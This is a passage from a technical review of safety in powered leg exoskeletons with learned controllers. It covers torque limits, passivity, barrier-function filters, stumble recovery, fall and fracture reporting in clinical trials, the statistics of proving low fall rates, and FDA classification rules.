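The motors on Molinaro and colleagues' hip-knee exoskeleton can deliver at most 15 N m. Even if the network's output were meaningless, a healthy wearer would have to resist no more than that at each joint, a small fraction of the torque the hip normally produces. The cap applies in every activity, including untested ones, but it does not remove the risk of a stumble.

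This protection weakens as the wearer's need for help grows. Suppose that a movement requires a torque N and that the wearer can produce W. A device that makes the movement possible must be able to supply N − W. If it applies that much in the wrong direction, the wearer can cancel it only if

W ≥ N − W, or W ≥ N/2

A person who can produce less than half the torque a movement requires is always weaker than a device that can supply the rest. If a movement needs 40 N m, a wearer who can produce 30 needs 10 from the motor and could easily overpower it. A wearer who can produce only 10 needs 30 from the motor, which would overpower them if a fault drove it in the wrong direction.

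A designer could set a high torque limit while the leg carries weight and a low one while it swings. The limit would then depend on detecting which phase the leg is in. If the learned gait phase estimate provides that information, the limit can fail at the same moment as the controller. A pressure switch under the foot would be a more independent source.

### Passivity and energy tanks

A device is passive if it can never give out more energy than it has taken in, plus what it stored at the start. For a joint turning at speed ω, this means that at every moment

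∫ τ·ω dt ≤ E₀

where τ is the device's torque on the wearer and E₀ is the energy stored at the start. Two passive systems joined together cannot feed a growing oscillation. The delayed spring described earlier, with a stiffness of 50 N m per radian and a delay of 0.1 seconds, is not passive. If the joint swings 0.1 radians each way once a second, the spring adds about 1 joule per cycle. With a store of 5 joules, a passivity limit would stop this after about five cycles.

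A strictly passive device could not power push-off stride after stride, because push-off adds energy. An energy tank makes the rule more flexible. The tank is a running total in the software that falls when the device adds energy and rises when the software replenishes it. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *ATP*, use one on an arm exoskeleton. A network trained in simulation controls 24 model muscles to copy the wearer's movement, and the resulting joint torques guide the motors. When the tank runs low, the exoskeleton follows these torques less closely until the tank refills.

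In tests with five people, the device reduced activity in the main target muscles by up to 48 per cent in one task, compared with no exoskeleton. This shows that a controller with an energy limit can still provide useful help. The evidence for safety is a mathematical proof and tests in which the controller stayed passive.

*Optimal Energy Shaping Control for a Backdrivable Hip Exoskeleton* (2022) presents a controller that keeps the combined system of person and device passive. *A Passivity-based Concurrent Whole-Body Control (cWBC) of Persistently Interacting Human-Exoskeleton Systems* (2017) achieves a similar result by tracking the system's total kinetic and potential energy. Passivity arguments commonly assume that the wearer is passive too, although muscles add energy and reflexes act after a delay.

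Passivity also does not ensure that a torque is helpful. A brake that locks the knee in mid-swing adds no energy but could easily cause a trip. An energy tank that holds enough for a useful push can also supply a harmful one, because turning a joint through 0.3 radians (17 degrees) with 15 N m takes 4.5 joules in either direction.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, h, measures how far the system is from the edge of a set of states that the designer considers safe. It is positive inside the set, zero at the edge and negative outside. A filter between the network and the motor enforces

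dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all. If the network's command τ_net meets this condition, it goes to the motor unchanged. Otherwise the filter finds the torque τ that minimises (τ − τ_net)² while meeting the condition, which is the smallest possible correction.

Take a straight leg swinging forward from the hip, with a moment of inertia J of 3 kg m² and a limit θ_max of 0.6 radians. Ignoring gravity and friction, the leg obeys J·θ̈ = τ + τ_w, where τ_w is the wearer's own torque. A suitable barrier is

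h = θ_max − θ − c·θ̇

With c = 0.1 seconds, h stays positive as long as the leg, at its present speed, would not reach the limit within 0.1 seconds. Substituting this into the condition gives

τ ≤ (J/c)·(α·h − θ̇) − τ_w

If the leg is at 0.35 radians and moving at 1 radian per second, h is 0.15. With α = 10 per second, the motor may apply up to 15 N m minus the wearer's torque. The filter passes a command of 12 N m unchanged if the wearer is relaxed, but reduces it to 5 N m if the wearer is pushing forward with 10 N m.

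The barrier function h has to include joint speed because torque acts on acceleration. *Neurotremor* uses only the joint angle in its barrier. The angle's rate of change is the joint's speed, which torque cannot change instantly. The 12 healthy volunteers who used the device had no device-related adverse events, but this is little evidence that the filter works.

### When the wearer's torque is unknown

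The guarantee depends on τ_w, which wearable sensors cannot measure directly. If the software estimates τ_w as zero while the wearer is pushing forward with 20 N m, the filter passes the 12 N m command. The correct limit is −5 N m, so the motor should be holding the leg back.

If the estimate is never wrong by more than 20 N m, the guarantee becomes looser but still holds in a weaker form:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h − ε, where ε = 20·c/J ≈ 0.67

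The barrier h can then fall no lower than −ε/α, or about −0.067 radians, so the leg could pass its limit by up to 4 degrees. Yu and colleagues derive a similar result for their hip exoskeleton and suggest intervening earlier to allow for the error. It is difficult to find an error bound that holds for every new wearer, especially during a stumble, when people push in unusual ways.

A designer can instead plan for the worst case. If the wearer might push with 40 N m, the limit in the example becomes −25 N m. The motor would then have to hold back even a relaxed wearer, which a 15 N m motor could not do. The same conflict arises in *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (2026), which uses a non-wearable robot arm. Its guarantee that the motors stay within their torque limits holds only while the person's force stays within a permitted set.

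### Barrier functions on people

In *Towards Variable Assistance for Lower Body Exoskeletons*, Gurriet, Tucker and colleagues (2019) tried barrier functions on eight able-bodied people wearing the full-support exoskeleton Atalante. While a leg was swinging, the wearer could move the hip and knee within a band around the planned path, and the motors intervened near its edges. The team measured the largest torques participants could produce, and at each step the software predicted the movement for both extremes of that range.

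The recorded joint angles stayed within the band, which was 4 degrees either side of the path in the main test. But as the team reduced the assistance and widened the band, an operator standing behind the exoskeleton had to help keep it stable. The filter treated each joint separately, and keeping each one close to its path does not ensure balance.

Yu and colleagues define safety in terms of balance instead. Their main quantity is

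s = (x − x_back)·(x_front − x)

where x is the horizontal position of the body's centre of mass, and x_back and x_front are the outer edges of the feet, with some added tolerance. The value is positive while the centre of mass lies between them. The barrier combines s with its rate of change, so the motors can act before the person is badly off balance, and no reference movement is needed.

Four non-disabled people tried the controller on a hip exoskeleton. Their average muscle effort fell by 41 per cent when they leaned and by 21 per cent when a treadmill made them slip, and they recovered sooner. These results are encouraging for people who can already catch themselves, but they don't measure how many falls the controller would prevent.

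*Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions* (Califano, Logmans and Roozing, 2024) uses a barrier to add damping when a robot arm has too much kinetic energy. This could limit how hard a limb strikes something, but again nobody wore the arm.

### A spring that weakens

A correct command can still produce the wrong torque if the hardware has changed. Many exoskeletons have a spring between the motor and the joint, and the controller sets the torque by stretching the spring. If the spring loses half its stiffness, the same stretch gives half the torque.

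*Compensating elastic faults in a torque-assisted knee exoskeleton* (Velasco-Guillen, Bliek and colleagues, 2024, *Journal of NeuroEngineering and Rehabilitation*) describes a controller that corrects for faults in the exoskeleton's spring. The controller compares the measured torque with the spring's stretch, estimates how the spring has changed and stretches it further. To imitate a fault, the team reduced the spring's initial tension to 75, 50 or 25 per cent of normal. Ten healthy people walked on a treadmill for 30 seconds with the normal spring and 30 seconds with each fault, both with and without the correction.

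Without correction, people felt less support as the fault became more severe, but with correction, their ratings of support did not differ significantly between fault levels. Ratings of comfort and trust did not differ significantly in any condition, so wearers may not lose trust in a device that is gradually failing.

The experiment supports the method for slow wear but not for a sudden break. The researchers changed the tension while participants stopped walking for ten seconds, and they restarted the estimator with the expected value. In real use, a cable could snap in mid-stride without warning. The faults also always reduced the torque, and peak torque averaged only 0.13 N m/kg. A fault that produced too much torque would be a harder test.

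### Helping the leg over an obstacle

Most of these protections limit the motor, whereas a stumble-recovery controller uses it to help the wearer recover. The controller must detect the stumble and select the right response within a fraction of a second.

In *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton*, Eveld, King and colleagues (2023) tested the assistance on three healthy adults. They attached about 6 kg to the lower leg with the exoskeleton to imitate an impairment. As participants walked on a treadmill in a harness, a 16 kg steel block caught the foot early in its swing. When a toe sensor detected the contact, the motor bent the knee for 225 milliseconds and then straightened it for another 225, with a peak torque of about 14.5 N m, to help the foot over the block.

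The team compared similar stumbles with and without this help. In nine of ten pairs, the trunk was tipping forward more slowly with help when the foot landed, and in eight the foot landed further forward. Both changes make a fall less likely. The trunk's forward lean improved in only four pairs.

The comparison with the ordinary walking controller may matter more for safety, because it shows that a device that assists normal walking well can hinder its wearer in a stumble. That controller made the knee follow a fixed path, so it straightened the leg just as the wearer was trying to bend it over the block. Compared with that controller, recovery assistance increased knee and thigh movement in all nine pairs and reduced forward lean in eight.

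Switching off assistance after a trip may not be the best response either. In an earlier study that Eveld and colleagues cite, healthy people stepped better after a trip when their hip and knee assistance continued than when it stopped. That device applied torques to help the leg swing without enforcing a path. A joint-moment controller also has no fixed path, so it might oppose the wearer less, but its response to a real trip would need testing.

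Three people are too few to establish how well the method works. The researchers chose these three from six candidates because the weight impaired them and the exoskeleton helped them. They also tuned the walking controller to each person, so the device was not user-independent. The method is meant for trips early in the swing. After a late trip, a motor that lifts the foot could make matters worse.

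### Reacting before the body does

Bayón, Keemink and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative ankle-exoskeleton control can reduce effort to recover balance after unexpected disturbances*, tested a controller that needs only the wearer's mass and pelvis height. It compares the body's forward speed with the average of the previous five strides. If the difference is large enough, the motors apply a torque at each ankle of

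τ = ±0.43·M·√(g·l)·ė·f

where M is body mass, l the height of the centre of mass, ė the excess speed and f the share of weight on that leg. The sign depends on whether the foot is in front of the body or behind it. A 65 kg person moving 0.2 metres a second too fast, with all the weight on one leg, would get about 17 N m.

Bayón and colleagues tested a controller on ten able-bodied people, who were pushed at the pelvis while walking. It detected about 89 per cent of the weaker pushes and 95 per cent of the stronger ones, in roughly 200 milliseconds. Activity in the soleus, a calf muscle, fell by about 10 per cent on the supporting leg, but measures of stability did not improve overall. The researchers suggest that the participants, being healthy, did not need better balance and so let the motor save them effort. The controller also relied on cameras and a force-measuring treadmill, so it could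 not yet work outdoors.

Similar studies have had mixed results. *Effects of a powered ankle-foot orthosis on perturbed standing balance* (Emmens, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij, 2018) found no significant change in how far pushes moved ten healthy people standing still. *Assisting walking balance using a bio-inspired exoskeleton controller* (Afschrift, van Asseldonk and colleagues, 2023) reports that imitating the ankle's natural response supported balance during walking and reduced muscle activity.

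Timing may explain part of the difference between saving effort and improving balance. *Exoskeletons need to react faster than physiological responses to improve standing balance* (Beck, Shepherd and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that pulled the floor backwards under ten people wearing powered boots. The boots applied 30 N m of torque either 68 or 171 milliseconds after the floor began to move. The body's own ankle response starts between those times, at about 130 milliseconds.

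With the early push, the floor had to move 9 per cent farther, or about 2 cm more than the 23.3 cm baseline, to make people lose their balance half the time. The late push made no significant difference. The early push also reduced the first response of the soleus by 18 per cent, but this did not cancel the benefit.

Bayón and colleagues' detector would be too slow to provide such an early push. Molinaro and colleagues' hip controller adds a deliberate 125-millisecond delay, which suits walking but gives it little chance of acting before the wearer's muscles do.

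Faster reactions also conflict with limits on how quickly torque can rise. Beck and colleagues' boots reached 30 N m in 50 milliseconds, a rate of 600 N m per second. Bayón and colleagues limited their device to 250 N m per second to prevent abrupt changes, and at that rate torque would take 120 milliseconds to reach 30 N m. Relaxing the limit would let the device help with recovery sooner, but a false alarm could then produce a sudden 30 N m push. In daily life, the controller would also have to select the direction of the push, which Beck and colleagues' experiment did not test because every floor movement was backwards.

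### Controlled falls

A person who cannot take a recovery step may need help to fall less hard. If a full-support device locks its joints when balance is lost, the wearer topples like a pole. The top of a 1.7-metre pole hits the floor at

√(3·g·L) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres a second

If the device instead bends the hips and knees, the hips have less far to fall. Hips that drop freely from 0.9 metres hit the floor at 4.2 metres a second, compared with 2.8 metres a second and less than half the energy from 0.4 metres. The impact may still cause a fracture, since many people with long-term paralysis have fragile bones.

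A fall leaves some time to act. A pole at rest with a 5-degree lean takes about a second to reach 45 degrees, although a walking person may fall faster. The motors have to work for the whole descent, absorbing about 370 joules to lower a 75 kg wearer by half a metre, not counting the exoskeleton's weight. If the fall began with a loss of power, only brakes or dampers that need no electricity could slow it.

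The best movement during a fall also depends on the fall's direction. Sitting down may soften a backward fall but do little to protect the hip in a sideways one. Designers can compare strategies in simulation or with dummies, but deliberately making a paralysed person fall to test them would be hard to justify. Users of devices such as Eve and ReWalk 7 still need a trained companion.

### Errors within every limit

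A late push at the ankle can point the toe down as the leg starts to swing, and it can get past all of these protections. Its torque is no larger than usual and rises no faster, the ankle stays within its range, and the program runs on time. Any energy tank that allows a normal push would also allow this one. A barrier could prevent the error only if it included the toe's height above the ground, which ankle sensors alone cannot measure.

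The same fault can also affect both the controller and its protections. If a slipped strap makes the thigh angle read 5 degrees too low, a barrier that uses the same sensor lets the leg go 5 degrees too far. A motor encoder or a switch under the foot could provide a separate check, but only if the software compares the two readings and responds safely when they disagree. If the wearer needs the motor to stay upright, the device has to keep supporting them while one of its sensors is wrong.

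## How falls and injuries are counted and how controllers are tested

Most published trials of wearable robots don't report how often people fall. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and Font-Llagunes, 2021) examined 87 studies of powered leg exoskeletons, mostly in people with spinal cord injury or stroke. Only 36 gave any information on adverse effects, and only one reported falls. Two patients in that study fell as they began to walk with forearm crutches, and a third fell while standing up, because of programming errors.

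*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury* (Louie, Eng and Lam, 2015) gives a different account of what seem to be the same falls. It reports that a tether caught the patients and that the causes were programming errors and faulty crutches. Being caught by a tether can count as a fall or a near-fall, so even this small count depends on the definition used. Five of the 15 studies in the review did not mention adverse events. They may have had none, or may not have recorded them.

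### How events drop out of the count

Trials also classify severity inconsistently. The 2021 review lists two broken foot bones and a severe over-straightening of the knee among "mild to moderate" events, alongside scraped skin and tired arms. Wright, Herzog and colleagues (2023) note in *Multicentric investigation on the safety, feasibility and usability* that earlier trials did not consistently treat fractures as serious.

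Researchers who sort events by cause can leave out falls. *Relevance of hazards in exoskeleton applications*, a survey-based study, left falls and collisions off its list of hazards because they usually follow from another event. That is reasonable in a study of causes. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts instability, falls and the resulting injuries first among nine risks of exoskeletons, and a designer needs to know how often the other eight lead to a fall.

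Near-misses are even more likely to go uncounted. In a Spanish trial of ABLE, an exoskeleton with powered knees, staff set the leg lengths wrongly for one participant. The knees could not straighten fully, so holding the person up took more torque than the motors could supply. Both the participant and the therapist felt the knee giving too little support, though the device still lowered the person into a chair. Nobody was hurt, so the trial recorded a "device deficiency" and not an adverse event. For someone studying missing torque, this may be the most informative event in the trial. The protocol *Exoskeleton Training for Spinal Cord Injury Neuropathic Pain (ExSCIP)* does require staff to log near-misses along with adverse events.

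Therapists also prevent falls without recording that they did so. In Wright and colleagues' study, staff rated the help each participant needed on a six-level scale, where "minimal assistance" meant one hand on the person or the device for occasional guidance or balance. That rating can be the same whether the hand stopped a fall or merely reassured the participant.

### Broken bones

The most serious published injuries are fractures, and several did not involve a fall. Bones below a spinal cord injury lose density over time, and standing up can put more load on them than they have carried in years. Gagnon, Escalona and colleagues (2018) trained 14 people with the Ekso exoskeleton (*Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users*). One broke both heel bones and left the programme after a single training session of 455 steps. The team had excluded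 anyone who could not stand for more than 30 minutes.

The largest trial, reported in *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 161 people at 15 centres for US veterans either to a wheelchair alone or to a wheelchair and a ReWalk 6.0 exoskeleton to use at home for four months. Two heel fractures were related to the exoskeleton. Both happened as the person first stood and stepped, without a fall. The radiology reports suggested that the bones might already have been cracked, so the team added foot X-rays to the screening and saw no more fractures related to the device. Another nine fractures came from wheelchair falls, transfers and other activities outside the exoskeleton.

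This does not show that the exoskeleton was safer than the wheelchair, because people spent most of their waking hours in the wheelchair. Exoskeleton users reported using the device for an average of 86 minutes a week over 7.7 weeks, or roughly 11 hours in total. The participants were also a selected group. The researchers excluded 210 of the 424 people screened, most often for low bone density, and each user needed a trained companion.

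*Retrospective safety evaluation of the atalante exoskeleton in a clinical setting* (Previnaire, Baillet and colleagues, 2026) cites a fracture rate of 3.4 per cent from earlier work. Lifeward, which makes the ReWalk, states in its *ReWalk Important Safety Information* that limb fractures are the most common reportable event and affect fewer than 4 per cent of users. The two figures are close, but without hours of use, neither gives the risk per hour in the device.

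### Two exoskeletons in the clinic

Few trials have compared injuries in an exoskeleton with injuries in the equipment it might replace. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* (Rodríguez-Fernández, Lobo-Prat and colleagues, 2025) reports a Spanish trial in which ten people with complete paraplegia trained with the ABLE exoskeleton and with their own rigid leg braces, in random order. Over about 100 sessions with each device, nobody fell, and staff recorded 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces. They judged that the device was related to two of the events with the exoskeleton and four of those with the braces.

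The gap of 14 events overstates the difference in harm, because eight of the 31 were hand and arm pain in one skilled brace user who had asked for harder training. The braces did cause worse skin injuries. But an adverse event is any harm during the trial, whatever its cause, so the totals also include a urinary infection that sent one participant to hospital over a weekend.

Event counts also depend on how strictly staff attribute events to the device. Wright and colleagues graded each event from "not related" to "related" and counted only the top grade as device-related. Their 24 participants had eight such events in 242 sessions with ABLE, all pain or skin lesions. That is 3.3 per 100 sessions, compared with about 2 in the Spanish trial. The difference could easily be chance, or reflect how willing each team was to choose "related" over "probably related". The exoskeleton's maker employed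 some of the researchers in both trials.

In a study sponsored by Wandercraft, Previnaire and colleagues reviewed the clinic records of 33 people with high spinal cord injuries who used the company's Atalante exoskeleton for a total of 546 sessions. They found one minor device-related problem, in a man who had low blood pressure, fatigue and dizziness. However, the study sorted events into muscle and joint problems, skin damage, circulation, pain and fractures, with no category for falls. Atalante is also meant to be used with a safety rail.

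In April 2025, nine months after the period these records covered, Wandercraft began recalling Atalante X because the device could lose sideways balance and cause the patient to fall, according to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025). The notice does not state that anyone fell. Even a hazard serious enough for a recall is hard to detect in records that have no place to report it.

### Reports from devices in use

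Manufacturers, clinicians and users can report problems with marketed devices to the FDA. The FDA's *TPLC* database, which follows products through their working life, lists 17 reports for powered leg exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025, with six in each of the last two years. One report mentions a device that tipped over and one mentions an unstable device. Between six and nine reports involve a fracture, but the exact number is unclear because one report can appear under several headings. Seven reports list no identified problem with the device or its use, and four contain too little information to classify.

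These numbers cannot be turned into a rate, because reporting is voluntary and the hours of use are unknown. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, a study of reports about a device that seals arteries, explains that voluntary reports to the same FDA system can suggest how devices fail but not how often. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021), issued after two battery packs caught fire while charging, lists 350 units in commerce. If all of them were used for 86 minutes a week, as in the veterans' trial, they would log about 26,000 hours a year. If nine in ten were unused, the total would be about 2,600 hours, and the same number of reports would mean ten times the risk per hour.

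Earlier recalls give little more detail. A database kept by ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, lists a 2017 recall of the ReWalk Personal 6.0 after complaints of an injury to both lower-leg bones. Follow-up studies should have provided better information, but Brennan (2016), in *FDA Warns Wearable Exoskeleton Manufacturer Over Post-Market Surveillance Failures*, reports that ReWalk failed to carry them out. The FDA had ordered the studies because a fall could cause serious injury or death.

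Recent reviews have found the same general pattern. In *Clinical Application of Wearable Devices in Stroke Rehabilitation*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies with 1,121 participants and found that adverse events were mostly mild and inconsistently reported. Leg devices caused more varied problems than arm devices, including knee pain, blisters and bruises. But the review also covers smartwatches and activity trackers, which apply no force that could make a wearer fall, and its 11 home studies mainly concern monitors and arm devices.

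### What this record says about learned control

Very little of this evidence concerns controllers trained on other people's data. All 25 exoskeletons in the 2021 review used fixed threshold rules to detect the gait phase or start a step, and about half moved the legs along preset paths. ABLE, a typical example, starts a step when it detects a change in the rotation of the thigh, and a therapist sets the parameters of that step beforehand. Clinical staff nearly always supervised the users, most of whom leaned on crutches, a walker or a cane. Users also moved slowly, averaging 0.26 metres a second in Louie and colleagues' review, whereas Molinaro and colleagues tested their learned hip controller at 0.6 to 1.9 metres a second.

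Some of the hazards carry over to learned controllers. Whatever software is running, a strap can rub the skin, a battery can overheat, and a fragile heel can break when the device makes its user stand. But supervised walking on a preset path cannot show how often errors specific to learned control occur, such as estimating a joint moment in the wrong direction or mistaking a shallow staircase for a ramp. Researchers have to test the controllers themselves to measure how often these errors happen.

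### From recordings to home use

Tests of a learned controller range from calculations on stored data to months of unsupervised wear, and each step adds a new source of danger.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses | Learned leg controllers so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-participant-out, on recordings | Estimation error for someone outside the training data | The wearer's reaction to a wrong torque | Many, for activity, gait phase and joint moment |
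| New people wearing the powered device | Instability, discomfort, effect on effort | Rare errors; everyday surroundings | Mostly groups of eight to ten healthy adults |
| Trips, slips or pushes in a harness | Whether the controller helps or hinders recovery | How often stumbles happen in daily life | Hardly any |
| Outdoor course | Errors on real ground and at changes of activity | Wear over weeks; very rare events | Three to ten healthy adults per study |
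| Home use | Falls and faults under real conditions | The exact cause, unless the device logs it | Apparently none published |

A leave-one-participant-out test trains the software N times, each time without one of the N participants, and averages the errors on the people left out:

Ē = (E₁ + E₂ + … + E_N) / N

The method needs few resources and directly addresses the problem of a new wearer, but it can still underestimate the error. If engineers try 50 network designs and keep the one with the lowest Ē, they have fitted the design to these N people, even though no network was tested on a person it was trained on. To avoid this, engineers can test the final design on a further group whose data nobody has looked at before. Tourk and colleagues did this with their ankle boots, using some people for development and others for testing. Splitting the data at random by time is a worse mistake,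 because neighbouring moments of the same stride then end up in both the training and the test data.

Only a test with the motors on includes the feedback loop in which torque changes the wearer's movement, which in turn changes the sensor readings. Scherpereel's simulated-only network failed in this loop. Researchers usually run these tests on a treadmill or in a laboratory with healthy adults, who can compensate for many errors without anyone noticing. Counting each time a helper steadied the wearer or stopped the device would help, and would take almost no effort.

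Waiting for wearers to stumble on their own takes a long time, so researchers make them stumble, using a harness to prevent injury. Eveld and colleagues tripped wearers with a steel block, but their walking controller was not learned, and they had tuned it to each wearer. Among learned joint-moment controllers, the nearest equivalent is Molinaro and colleagues' test of three people walking as their dizziness wore off. It is therefore still unknown, even for healthy adults, whether a learned joint-moment controller would help or oppose someone who catches a toe. Harness tests are also biased, because people walk more carefully after being tripped once.

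Outdoors, researchers do not have the force plates that supply the true joint moment, so they cannot calculate the estimation error. Tourk and colleagues instead had observers label video, and found that their detector missed about four times as much unfamiliar movement outdoors as in recordings. Slade and colleagues relied on walking speed and energy use.

Home use exposes people to problems that a research team normally prevents, such as a badly fastened strap, a wet floor or a flat battery. Only one of the 87 studies in the 2021 review measured benefits at home. It tested the Keeogo exoskeleton on people with multiple sclerosis, who walked and climbed stairs more slowly with it than without. The later veterans' trial shows how little data a home trial can produce. In 403 reported instances of not using the exoskeleton, the most common reason, at 44 per cent, was that no companion was available.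 Having a companion makes falls less likely during the trial, so researchers cannot tell how safe the device would be without one.

### Why studies measure energy instead of falls

In the 2021 review, tests of walking ability, such as speed over ten metres, made up 44 per cent of all outcome measures. Movement analysis accounted for 17 per cent and energy use for 14 per cent. Balance and the amount of help people needed, counted as one category, made up 13 per cent. Studies of learned controllers have concentrated even more on two measures, estimation error and metabolic energy use.

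Arithmetic explains much of this preference. Take the hip device's average energy saving of 5.4 per cent on level ground, with its standard deviation of 5.6 points. For the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people required is approximately

n = 7.84 × (5.6 / 5.4)² ≈ 8

or about ten after a correction for small samples. Now suppose that a better controller halved the share of users who fall in a year, from p₁ = 10 per cent to p₂ = 5 per cent. Each of two groups would need

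n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 430

people, followed for a year. A laboratory can measure ten people's breathing in a few weeks, but no exoskeleton trial so far has come close to enrolling 860.

Tripping participants deliberately makes falls common, which brings the required sample back to a manageable size. The prosthesis users described earlier fell after 15 of 26 trips. By the same formula, detecting a halving of that rate would require about 42 trips with each controller, or somewhat more if each person is tripped repeatedly, because repeated trips of one person provide less information than trips of different people.

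Researchers can also measure how close someone came to losing balance. One option is the margin of stability,

b = u − X

where u is the position of the edge of the supporting foot and X is the extrapolated centre of mass, which lay 0.36 m ahead of the body's centre of mass in the earlier walking example. If the front of the leading foot lands 0.40 m ahead, the margin is 4 cm. If a wrong hip torque makes it land 7 cm short, the margin is −3 cm and the person cannot stop without another step. A negative margin is not a fall, since ordinary forward walking relies on the next step arriving. Changes in the margin and its sideways value are more informative.

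Such measures cannot replace counting near-falls, however, because they can miss disturbances that the wearer feels, as in Naseri and colleagues' study. Researchers need to define a near-fall in advance, for instance as an extra step to the side, a grab at a handrail, or a helper taking the person's weight. In harness experiments, a sensor can measure the load on the rope. One common rule counts a fall when the rope carries more than 30 per cent of body weight, and a lower threshold can flag a near-fall.

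### Shared benchmarks

Two laboratories that both report "no falls" may have tested different things. EUROBENCH, a European project, aims to establish standard benchmarks so that researchers can compare exoskeletons, according to Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues' review. Wright and colleagues built a reusable clinical protocol from the most common entry criteria, training methods and outcome measures in 13 earlier trials. At each session, if the therapist thought it safe, participants stood up, walked ten metres, turned around and sat down with as little help as possible. Staff checked skin and pain before and after, and recorded any falls.

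A protocol like this makes results from ordinary use comparable, but it includes no disturbances, so a controller that fails only during a stumble could pass every session. Wearers are also harder to standardise than equipment. Every laboratory can use a 16 kg obstacle, but trying a user-independent controller on ten students is a different test from trying it on ten stroke survivors. A useful benchmark would therefore need to specify the range of wearers and report the result for the wearer it served worst as well as the average.

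Software tested only on recordings is easier to compare because everyone can use the same public data, as Bonyani and colleagues did for activity recognition.

### How much a test without falls can prove

Suppose that a share p of all future users would fall during a certain test. The probability that n randomly chosen users all get through it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean result one time in 20 is the 95 per cent upper bound:

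p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| People tested, none of whom fell | Upper bound on the share who would fall |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

When nobody falls in a test of more than about 30 people, 3/n is a good approximation of the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would fall. If nobody falls among ten people, the true share may be close to zero, but the test alone cannot rule out that a quarter of users would fall. Most online tests of learned controllers have had about ten participants.

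The calculation assumes that the participants are a random sample of future users, that one person's fall does not affect another's chances, that everyone gets the same controller and the same test, and that observers notice every fall. The first assumption is the weakest. A bound of 26 per cent from a test of ten healthy volunteers in their twenties applies only to similar people, not to stroke survivors. An adaptive controller violates the assumption that everyone gets the same controller.

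The bound also applies only to a test of the same length. If 299 people each walk for an hour without a fall, the risk is probably below 1 per cent per hour. Someone who faced a risk of exactly 1 per cent in each of 200 hours a year would have a probability of

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

of falling at least once that year. If the risk per hour is constant and the same for everyone, what matters is the total time T, and the upper bound on the rate after no falls is about 3/T. Showing that users fall less than once in 200 hours would then take 600 hours of walking without a fall. In practice the risk is probably highest in the first hours, when a new wearer is still learning, so 600 hours from experienced users would be misleading.

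The usual formula for a confidence interval does not suit rare events, as Previnaire and colleagues' study of Atalante shows. They report an average event rate of 0.63 per cent per session, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.56 to 1.81 per cent, even though a rate cannot be negative. The formula assumes a bell curve, but 32 patients had a rate of zero and one had a rate of 20 per cent. An exact calculation based on the number of patients affected is more informative. One of 33 patients had a device-related event, so the upper bound on the share of similar patients who would have one is about 14 per cent.

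### Errors per step and the limits of more data

Accuracy per step sounds more reassuring than it is, because people take so many steps. A controller that is right on 99.9 per cent of steps makes

5,000 × 0.001 = 5

errors in a day of 5,000 steps. If one error in 1,000 led to a fall, this wearer would fall 1.8 times a year, and if one in 100,000 did, about once in 55 years. Nobody has measured that fraction for any learned controller. The average also assumes that errors are spread evenly. If all five happened in a row on the same staircase, the wearer would have no good step in between to recover.

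To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller makes fewer than one dangerous error a year, a team would need about 5.5 million steps without such an error. This assumes that the user takes 5,000 steps a day, or about 1.8 million a year. At 100 steps a minute, the test would take more than 900 hours of walking.

It is tempting to collect those hours from a few willing participants, and a large number of samples can make a small study look big. But samples from the same person resemble one another. If N people each take k steps, and ρ is the correlation between errors on two steps by the same person, the data are worth about

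n_eff = N·k / [1 + (k − 1)·ρ]

independent steps. Ten people taking 5,000 steps each provide 50,000 steps. With a correlation of 0.1, these are worth only 100 independent ones. Doubling the number of steps per person would still leave 100, while doubling the number of people would give 200. Molinaro and colleagues' ten million instants are a good way to look for large errors within a small group of able-bodied adults, but consecutive instants are milliseconds apart and nearly identical.

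For safety, the few people whom the controller serves badly matter more than the precision of the average. Suppose that 5 per cent of future users walk in a way that makes the controller fail on most slopes. The probability that a group of ten contains none of them is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent

and it stays at 60 per cent whether each participant walks for ten minutes or ten months. With 59 participants it falls to just under 5 per cent. Researchers can do better than chance by deliberately recruiting people with unusual gaits, although the group would then no longer be a random sample and the simple bound on falls would not apply to users as a whole.

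## Approval rules and safety standards

US and European regulators require exoskeleton makers to identify hazards, reduce them and justify the risks that remain. Neither US nor European law sets a maximum fall rate or a minimum number of test participants. The evidence a maker needs depends largely on the device's stated purpose. A company that sells a hip exoskeleton to help people walk after a stroke needs clinical evidence, but it may need none if it sells the same motors and software to hikers.

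### The US rule for medical exoskeletons

The FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) puts powered exoskeletons for paralysed or weakened limbs in class II, the middle of three risk classes. The FDA wrote the rule in response to an application for the ReWalk exoskeleton. The maker of any later device files a premarket notification, or 510(k), to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The maker must also meet "special controls" for this type of device. The table lists those that matter most for a learned controller.

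| Special control | What the maker must provide | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Verification, validation and a hazard analysis | How to verify a trained network |
| Simulated use | Proof that commands and safeguards work in the worst case, including after wear | What the worst case is for a network |
| Clinical testing | Evidence of safe use with the proposed supervision, obstacles and terrain | How many people, and whether they also supplied training data |
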